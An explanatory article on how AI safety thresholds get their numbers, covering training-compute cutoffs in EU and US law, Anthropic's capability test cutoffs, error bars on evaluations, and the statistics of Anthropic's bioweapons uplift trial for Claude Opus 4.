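# Where the Numbers in AI Safety Thresholds Come From

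## What a safety threshold is and how a number gets into one

An AI safety threshold is the value of a measurement at which a stated action becomes required, allowed or forbidden. Developers and lawmakers use thresholds to decide which models need outside scrutiny, stronger protection against theft and misuse, or a delay before release. Some thresholds apply to the amount of computation used to train a model. Others apply to a model's score on a test of hacking, biology or programming, to the share of harmful requests it declines, or to the reading that determines whether an automatic monitor blocks a conversation.

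One such number appears in the 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4, a model from the company Anthropic. The test consists of 42 programming problems from real software projects, and the cutoff is an average pass rate above 50% over ten runs. Claude Opus 4 solved 16.6 of the 42, or 39.5%. It would also have stayed below a 40% cutoff, but by only a fifth of a problem. The choice of cutoff mattered more for later models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved 21.24 problems out of a slightly larger set of 45, or about 47%, which is below 50% but well above 40%. Anthropic says it chose 50% because its threshold concerns a model that reliably completes "a majority" of such tasks. In its account of the test, it did not explain why a majority is the point to worry about, or link any particular amount of danger to 50% rather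 than 40% or 60%.

### The four parts of a threshold

A threshold has four parts: a measurement, a cutoff, an action, and a person who decides. People usually quote only the cutoff, though the other parts can matter just as much.

The measurement includes elicitation as well as a list of questions. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, for example by refining the instructions or supplying better tools. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on speeding up a piece of code, the best speedup was 190 times with its standard scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and keep working) and 427 times with an experimental one.

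Anthropic committed to fairly little if a model reached the cutoff in the 42-problem test. It aimed to have met, or be close to meeting, its ASL-3 Security Standard by then, which is a set of protections against theft of the model. A cutoff of 40% would therefore have made that aim apply earlier, but it would not have stopped a release. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out in February 2026, Anthropic already had the protections required at a higher threshold, so reaching the cutoff then would have changed little.

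At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether a model has reached a threshold, using test results as one input. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of research tasks for which the company had set a rule-out score of 0.6, below which it would judge that a model lacked the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic still concluded that the model did not have this ability, partly because none of 18 staff members surveyed thought it did. This broke no rule, because Anthropic had said that passing 0.6 would lead to closer scrutiny, not new safeguards.

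In aviation, the regulator sets the limit, not the manufacturer. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators should in principle do the same for AI through democratic processes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also calls regulators the most legitimate actors to set thresholds. So far, AI developers have mostly written their own thresholds, run the tests and judged the results, although government institutes in the United States and Britain also tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its release.

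### Frontier safety frameworks and the kinds of threshold

Developers announce most of these thresholds in a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on dangerous capabilities in the most capable ("frontier") models. It typically names the capabilities that worry the company, the level at which each calls for stronger safeguards, and the conditions for holding back a release or halting development. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests models, counts twelve frameworks published by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to describe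 how they define and assess thresholds, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The provisions that METR quotes let the companies set the threshold values.

Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) presents this as a compromise between people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them late or never. The first group gets a promise of safeguards without the second having to give up much beyond the cost of testing.

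The "if" condition varies between thresholds. A compute threshold uses the total number of arithmetic operations in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Developers can count operations easily and forecast them early, but the count is a crude proxy for a risk nobody can measure directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, concedes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a compute threshold may miss dangerous small models while giving evaluators too many harmless large ones to test, and recommends it at best as a first filter.

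A capability threshold, the most common kind in the frameworks, is a level of model ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Most are written in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's policy, for instance, refers to the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction, and Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. The number comes in at the next step, when someone has to decide what test result counts as significant help.

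A risk threshold defines how much harm, at what probability, is too much. Koessler and colleagues consider this the most principled kind of threshold but also the hardest to use, because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

Finally, a threshold can apply to safeguard performance, such as the share of harmful requests that a model must decline. Campos and colleagues pair safeguard thresholds with capability thresholds. The risk a developer will tolerate, the capability level at which it will act, and the minimum performance of its safeguards are linked, so setting any two determines the third.

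### From harm to score

A fully reasoned cutoff on a test would need a chain of six links:

1. a harm to avoid
2. a probability of that harm that society, or whoever decides, will tolerate
3. a capability that would push the probability above that level
4. a test that stands in for the capability
5. a score on the test that indicates the capability
6. a margin for error, so that action comes before the estimated point of danger

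Any of these steps can fail, including the first. Anthropic considers a single incident catastrophic if it can cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill thousands of people. It has set no formal threshold for hacking ability because it does not know whether a single cyberattack could do that much harm. It might have needed one if it had set a lower bar for catastrophe. The British government's National Risk Register uses a figure of tens of billions of pounds or more than 1,000 deaths, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

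Campos and colleagues illustrate the second link with a tolerance of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. When they wrote, no developer had stated a tolerance in that form. They argue that developers set one anyway through their choice of safeguards, but that outsiders cannot tell what it is. The third link needs a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability leads to damage, with an estimate for each step.

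Most of the practical compromise happens at the fourth link. The ideal test for help with biological weapons would give determined novices a laboratory, a budget and the model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that lacks the model. Nobody can run that experiment. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a range of substitutes, from laboratory work with a harmless organism to plain questions about biology, and notes that most existing tests are near the easier end. A model that fails these easy tests probably cannot do the harder, dangerous task, but a model that passes may or may not be able to.

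Even a good test does not determine where the cutoff should be. Anthropic uses a set of "creative biology" questions to test its models. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% in a preliminary trial on part of the set, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 59.3%. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear where to set the threshold for a "concerning score", and it treats the test as only a weak signal. The last link is the margin, which the Carnegie Endowment primer calls a "buffer". With a buffer, the developer acts when tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present.

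The 50% cutoff on software problems follows only part of this chain. Anthropic named a harm (AI progress that outpaces the company's methods of assessing risk) and a capability (a wide range of programming tasks that take two to eight hours), but it gave no probability for the harm. The test uses problems that Anthropic estimated would take more than one hour, which is not quite the capability it named. Anthropic also wrote that there was no "bright line" at which the danger begins, though it expected very high risks at its top threshold.

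### Six sources of a cutoff

When the chain is incomplete, the cutoff's value has to come from somewhere else. The six sources below are a working classification, not an established one, and one number can have several sources.

- A model of harm: experts estimate which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's odds of planting malware in a large company by ten percentage points, and the developer sets the cutoff at that task.
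- A human baseline: on a test of virology knowledge, Anthropic considers the threshold reached when a model matches the 22.1% that experts averaged.
- The level of existing systems: Microsoft looks at how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models that anyone can download.
- Experience of failures: aviation regulators set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure with the help of data on how aircraft fail.
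- A cost budget: a company whose staff can read 500 flagged conversations a day might set its monitor so that it flags about 500.
- Convention or negotiation: statisticians usually work with 95% confidence, and few of them could say what is special about 95.

The 50% cutoff is based partly on convention, since a majority is a common place to draw a line, and partly on human performance, since the company chose the problems by how long they take a person.

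Only the first source connects a number to danger by argument, and only the fourth does so by observation. AI developers mostly lack such observations because the catastrophes in question have not happened. A human baseline measures how well people do on a test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39.7% on the virology test, well above the experts, but how much more dangerous that makes it depends on how much the experts' score had to do with making a weapon.

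A different weakness of comparing a model with existing systems is that the baseline moves. If each new model may add a little risk to what its predecessors already allow, ten releases can add a lot without any one of them crossing a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the same criticism of most frameworks and warns that intolerable risks may gradually come to look normal. For this reason or a similar one, some developers have fixed the baseline at a past date. OpenAI compares a model's help to novices in biology and chemistry with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's initial assessments use a 2023 baseline. The opposite worry is that a fixed standard puts careful developers at a disadvantage to less careful ones. Both companies' frameworks allow them to relax safeguards in some circumstances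 if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

Even when a threshold's number is only a convention, fixing it in advance makes it harder for a company to see a result and then decide that the result is fine.

### Error bars, false positives and missed cases

A test score is an estimate. A model can get a different score when it answers the same questions again, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, and it would get a different score again on other questions of the same kind. An error bar is a range around the score that shows how far off it might plausibly be. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that most question-and-answer tests of language models lacked error bars. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing such tests, adds that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between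 two models.

For a test with N questions and a pass rate p, the textbook standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), and a 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If a model solves 21 of 42 problems, the range is roughly 35% to 65%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated data to show that this formula tends to give error bars that are too narrow on small tests. At 100 questions, its "95%" ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and when a model gets every question right, the range has zero width. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives about 36% to 64% for 21 out of 42. Both ranges include 40% and 60%. Averaging over ten runs, as Anthropic does, narrows the range by removing most of the model's own randomness, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which 42 problems are in the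 test.

Measurement errors lead to two kinds of decision error: false positives, where something harmless raises an alarm, and missed cases, where something dangerous doesn't. In a capability test, a model that has memorised the answers can cause a false positive, and weak elicitation can cause a missed case. In a monitor, the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, enough to swamp a hundred real ones.

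Moving a cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower pass mark on a test of dangerous skills lets fewer dangerous models through but puts unnecessary safeguards on more harmless ones. Using two cutoffs can make this trade-off less severe. On its long-form virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and a score above 80% as ruling it in, and it does further testing on models that score in between.

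## Training compute: 10^25 and 10^26 operations

The best-known thresholds in AI law apply to training compute, which developers usually count in FLOP, or operations on decimal numbers. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to tell the US government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The EU AI Act sets its cutoff at 10^25, and California and New York later used 10^26 in their own laws.

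These numbers are total operations over a whole training run, but some press reports treat them as operations per second. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, an Associated Press story from 2024, describes 10^26 as a number of calculations "each second", and PYMNTS, a payments news site, made the same mistake about the EU's guidelines. The confusion is understandable, because Biden's order also set a threshold for computing clusters that was a rate, 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or almost 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

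### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

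Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This matches the figure from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. It is almost four times the EU cutoff but well under half the US one. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both cutoffs.

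The other method starts from the hardware: the number of chips, how long they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached in practice. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for developers. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the hardware method to estimate the cost of reaching each threshold. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed and costing $2 an hour each. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for a total of $104 million. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would cost a tenth of that.

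Outsiders often have neither set of inputs, because many developers don't publish them. Epoch AI then estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, Epoch's estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell which side of the threshold a model is on, even though its developer usually can.

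### Where 10^26 came from

Biden's order required reports but did not stop anyone from training or releasing a model. A company training a model above the threshold had to describe its training plans, its protections against theft of the model, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined other technical conditions, which the Secretary was to update regularly.

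The Biden administration gave no reason for either number in the order itself. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, describes proposals to set the initial threshold above the compute of every model already in use, some at 10^26 and others at 10^27. The largest model known in October 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, so the order's threshold was nearly five times that.

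The same article argues for treating biology separately because specialised models can be dangerous with very little compute. Its example is MegaSyn, a program for finding new drugs. When researchers set it to seek out toxicity instead of avoiding it, it proposed tens of thousands of molecules in less than six hours. This is a good reason for a lower threshold, but not for 10^23 in particular.

President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. A month later, Elon Musk's xAI released Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 operations in the data from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). So while the order was in force, no company released a model known to exceed its main threshold.

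California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of at least $100 million. According to KSL, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, justified the compute number by saying it would exempt many models that, on the evidence at the time, could not cause critical harm. He said developers had already tested the models on the market for highly hazardous capabilities, and the bill would not cover those models.

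Wiener's argument supports putting the cutoff somewhere above the models of 2024. The largest of those used about 5 × 10^25 operations, and tests on them could not show whether danger begins at 6 × 10^25, at 10^27 or at no particular amount of compute. The tests also measured the models only as they were then. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research on improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting or extra training on a specific task. Many of these raise a model's abilities as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase, at far lower cost.

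The $100 million condition would have mattered more over time. At the prices Clark assumed, a 10^26 training run cost almost exactly that much, so the two conditions covered nearly the same models. As chips became cheaper, a run of that size would have cost less than $100 million, and the bill would no longer have covered the model.

California tried again with Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025. It also sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, but it drops the training-cost test and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also uses 10^26.

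### The EU's 10^25, and the models of the day

Under Article 51 of the EU's law, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU's count is broader than the usual one because it covers fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and the computation used to generate artificial training data, as well as the main training run.

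The European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the law's preamble, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of what a model can do. It describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as technology changes, and gives no reason for choosing 10^25 over any other value.

One common explanation is that American lawmakers meant their cutoffs to sit just above existing models, while European lawmakers meant theirs to catch the largest ones. The table compares each cutoff with the training compute of the largest model known when officials adopted it. The model figures are later estimates, and legislators had rougher ones at the time.

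| Measure | Cutoff | Largest known model (Epoch AI's estimate) | Cutoff divided by that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.8 |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | 10^25 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| California SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | 2 |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | 0.2 |
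| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10^26 | Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | 0.2 |

The first three rows fit the explanation. GPT-4 is at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the nearest power of ten that leaves it out is 10^26, and the nearest that includes it is 10^25. Drafters would have set the cutoff above or below existing systems and chosen a round number. Wiener confirmed this reasoning for his own bill, but for the executive order and the EU's law it remains an inference from the timing.

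The last two rows don't fit. By September 2025, the largest known model had been trained with five times 10^26 operations, so Wiener's argument from a year earlier, that the threshold exempted every model on the market, no longer held. California had kept the same number, but it now covered the largest models of the day, much as the EU's threshold had in 2024.

### Rebuttals, modified models and a lower threshold

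The EU's 10^25 threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, developers allocate compute well in advance, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. The burden of proof is on the developer, and if the Commission finds the argument too weak, the duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its abilities or number of users.

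Under a separate rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, equivalent to training it on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The Commission calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning will never reach.

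Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed values apply when the company cannot know or estimate the compute used to train the original model. For a model with systemic risk, the value is a third of 10^25 operations. SB 1047 had a similar provision but used a single number for everyone. Fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new regulated model.

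Either rule could miss an important modification. If improvements that use little compute after training can raise capability as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, a company could make a model much more capable while using far less than a third of the original training compute.

The Commission also uses compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. A draft of its guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 operations, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records, and the final version raised it to 10^23. For this threshold the Commission did publish some of its working, in an annex on the training compute of models with about one billion parameters. By the 6ND formula, a model of that size reaches 10^22 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion, so the change amounts to assuming ten times as much training text.

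### A poor proxy or a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, argued in a July 2024 paper that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the Associated Press that the measure was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting better performance from smaller models.

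*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. Developers can also shift computation from training to use by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) adds distillation, in which a small model learns some of a large model's abilities from its outputs, using less training compute than the large model needed.

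Compute tracks general ability fairly well among models of the same generation. Epoch AI's benchmark method estimates compute from test scores, and it could not get within a factor of 2.2 on average if the two were unrelated. Its curves use only models with about the same efficiency or better, though, so they show little about comparisons across several years. They also concern general tests, and a model's score on mathematics questions is not a close measure of its usefulness to a criminal. Specific abilities can also appear abruptly as compute increases. The smaller versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations.

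Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defend compute thresholds as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* agrees and gives practical reasons for using compute. Developers can estimate it before training begins, when the model cannot yet be tested, and a regulator can check it afterwards. A compute threshold also leaves out universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs. Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, called the number "sort of the best thing we have". He accepted that it does not capture exactly what regulators want, but did not think this was a good reason to do nothing.

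The filter argument is strong for harmless models that exceed 10^25 operations, because their developers have to do some testing and paperwork, and the testing can then show that the models are harmless. It is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter doesn't select them for testing. Hooker's objection is mostly about these models. The EU has a partial remedy in the Commission's power to designate smaller models, but someone has to notice the model first. The US order's only remedies were the lower threshold for biology and the Commerce Department's power to revise the numbers.

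How much this matters depends on whether new dangers appear first in the largest models. If they do, regulators using a filter see each danger early and have some time to prepare before models trained with less compute pose it too. A specialised tool like MegaSyn doesn't follow that pattern.

### The dispute over raising 10^25

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports an average of about two more a month during 2024 and more than 30 by June 2025. Epoch's list from mid-2025 has 33 models. Six of them have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so close to the threshold that a small error could remove them from the list. Epoch believed another 22 models were below the threshold but could not rule them out. The list counts each large training run once and leaves out the many fine-tuned versions.

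Secondary reports give conflicting numbers. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy's website, reported in 2026 that Epoch's count of models had risen from 12 on April 20 to more than 30 in May. Epoch had already listed 33 a year earlier, so 12 cannot have been the total.

Clark had predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more models than it expected. In a 2025 study, Epoch AI's median projection was that about 30 notable models would exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for 2030 ranged from 61 models in the conservative scenario to 528 in the aggressive one. Epoch concluded that regulators who rely on a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

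The European Commission can raise the EU's number without a new law. It can use a delegated act, a piece of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. France and Germany pressed for a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), a report for the news service MLex. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a new rebuttal mechanism.

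Whether the EU should raise or lower its threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. Recital 111 names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it, but these can justify changes in opposite directions. If the aim is to single out the most advanced models, the threshold would need to rise as the largest training runs grow. When the EU adopted its law, the threshold was a fifth of the compute used to train the largest known model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run since then, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the same ratio would now give a threshold of about 10^26.

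Suppose instead that the aim is to catch every model at least as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations at the end of 2023. If algorithms have doubled in efficiency every nine months, three years of progress would lower the cutoff to about 6 × 10^23. The two answers differ by a factor of 160. The law's wording better supports the first, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The argument for the second is that a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2023 can still do so after larger models appear.

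The Commission planned to brief EU countries on a revision in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens more models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models took effect that August.

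## Bioweapons uplift: 2.8 times and 5 times

A compute threshold is based on the size of a training run, whereas an uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. One group attempts a task with the model and another without it. The uplift is how much better the first group does, expressed as a ratio or a difference.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran an uplift trial on planning a biological weapon. According to its *System Card* (2025), the company concluded from its threat analysis that a "total uplift" of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would mean significant additional risk. An uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

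People can criticize these numbers partly because Anthropic published them. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a Future of Life Institute comparison of seven developers, lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear cutoffs for any of their individual biology tests.

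### The trial

Anthropic recruited 8 to 10 people for each group through two contracting firms. They had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Participants could use any software, including Claude's research tools, but got no hints on how to use it. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

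| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk* (2025) reports that participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical mistakes than the control group, though every participant made some. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model, which was probably weaker than the released one.

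### Is 2.53 below 2.8?

The ratio for Opus 4 is 0.27 below the lower cutoff. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on what the "±" stands for, which Anthropic did not define. It could be a standard deviation, which describes how much individual scores vary, or a standard error, which describes how uncertain the average is. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so for a group of nine, a standard deviation of 13 points gives a standard error of about 4.3.

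If T and C are the average scores with and without the model, and s_T and s_C are their standard errors, the relative standard error of the ratio T/C is approximately:

√((s_T/T)² + (s_C/C)²)

This comes to 19% for Opus 4 with standard errors of 4.3 points, and 56% with standard errors of 13 points. The table gives the resulting 95% ranges, calculated on the logarithm of the ratio, as is usual for ratios.

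| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The second reading is hard to believe because it implies that individual scores in the control group had a standard deviation of about 39 points around an average of 25%. That is possible only if most people scored near zero and a few scored near 100% without any help from the model. The first reading is much more plausible, but even under that reading the trial could not distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of 2.8.

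On the first reading, the trial still showed that people with Opus 4 did clearly better than people without a model and people with Sonnet 4. The whole range for Sonnet 4 is below 2.8. Anthropic therefore had a reason to treat the two models differently, even though the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below the cutoff.

The grading adds uncertainty that these ranges leave out. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from earlier in 2025, gave that model an uplift of about 2.1 times. Deloitte later updated its rubric, which lowered the same model's uplift to 1.53. That change is about twice the gap between Opus 4 and the cutoff, yet Anthropic left the cutoff at 2.8. Opus 4's uplift would have been about 3.5 under the old rubric if it had differed by the same proportion.

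### Could any model reach 5?

Anthropic gave no formula for total uplift, but its results show that it divided one group's average score by the control group's. With a control score of 25%, a perfect score of 100% would give a ratio of 4, and a ratio of 5 would require a score of 125%. Ho and Berg pointed this out soon after the release. They added that Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores, and that a ratio of 5 might make sense if scores could exceed 100%.

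The control groups in the trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored too high for a ratio of five to be possible. They averaged 24% and 27%, which allow maximum ratios of about 4.2 and 3.7. A ratio of five is possible only when people without the model average 20% or less.

The cutoff of 0.8 for raw uplift doesn't solve the problem. The most natural definition is the difference between the two scores, which was 0.38 for Opus 4. A difference of 0.8 would have required a score of 105%. Ho and Berg suggested another formula, in which one divides the difference by the score with the model:

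raw uplift = (T − C)/T = 1 − C/T

A total uplift of 5 then gives a raw uplift of exactly 0.8, so the two cutoffs would be the same threshold in different units. This is still a guess, though it fits the numbers well. The simple difference between scores would also fit if the control group scored 20%, because a rise from 20% to 100% is a fivefold increase and a difference of 0.8. Assuming that 100% was the maximum score, Anthropic's actual control group scored too high for the upper cutoff to be reached under either definition.

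The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests how this came about. In it, Anthropic attached the 5 and the 2.8 to a "real-world" trial, which would also test people's hands-on skill, persistence and access to materials. Perhaps only 4% of people would succeed in such a trial without AI, so a fivefold increase to 20% would be possible. Anthropic then adopted "a similar uplift threshold" for its written trial. The Opus 4 system card no longer includes "real-world" beside the two numbers.

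Anthropic described this borrowing as conservative. The reasoning is that a model can help with a plan more easily than with the work itself, so the ratio in a written trial should reach any given level before the real-world ratio does. That may often be right, but it can fail when the control group scores high. Suppose people without AI score 25% in the written trial but have a 1% chance of success in reality. A model that gave everyone a perfect plan would raise the written score to 100%, a ratio of only 4, but it might raise the real chance of success to 10%, a ratio of 10.

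Anthropic already had a more usable cutoff. Before the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials, it had registered that an average score of 80% with the model would indicate the dangerous capability, and that a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Opus 4's 63% fell between these scores. Anthropic did not mention the 80% cutoff when it reported the Opus 4 trial, and by February 2026 it was listing a single threshold for the trial, 2.8 times.

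### What Anthropic published about the threat

Anthropic did describe the threat in words. Its threshold refers to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The company prioritized biological weapons that could cause a pandemic, because the damage could spread far beyond the original target. It also said it estimated how often people would succeed at the whole process with and without an AI model, and used a "probabilistic model" to translate uplift in a test into real-world uplift.

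These are sensible factors to base a threshold on, but in the two system cards Anthropic gave no estimate of how many people might try, how likely they would be to succeed without AI, or how much added risk it considered acceptable. It said that some of its thresholds and results in this field were too sensitive to publish, and that it shared its full assessment with its outside testers. Someone with only the published material can't work out why the lower cutoff is 2.8 rather than 2 or 4.

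The missing success rate matters most, because without it a ratio doesn't show how many more attempts would succeed. If one attempt in 10,000 would succeed without AI, tripling the rate adds two successes per 10,000 attempts. If one in 100 would succeed, tripling the rate adds 200 per 10,000. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discusses the likelihood of an attack and cites Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report on turning capability tests into risk estimates. Anthropic concluded only that AI could "materially increase" the likelihood, with a great deal of uncertainty.

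Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed rubric could help an attacker. They doubt that this explains all the gaps, and they are surely right, because knowing the maximum score in the trial, the formula for raw uplift or the meaning of "±" would not help anyone build a weapon.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold for unacceptable risk, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the dangerous capability. It released Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Standard, a stronger set of protections against misuse and theft, and kept Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 Standard.

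Anthropic never found that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for stronger protections, but its policy also required them for a model that the company could not yet show to be sufficiently far below that threshold. *Activating ASL-3 Protections* calls the new safeguards precautionary and says that the company might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. The safeguards included automatic monitors that block a narrow class of weapons information and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

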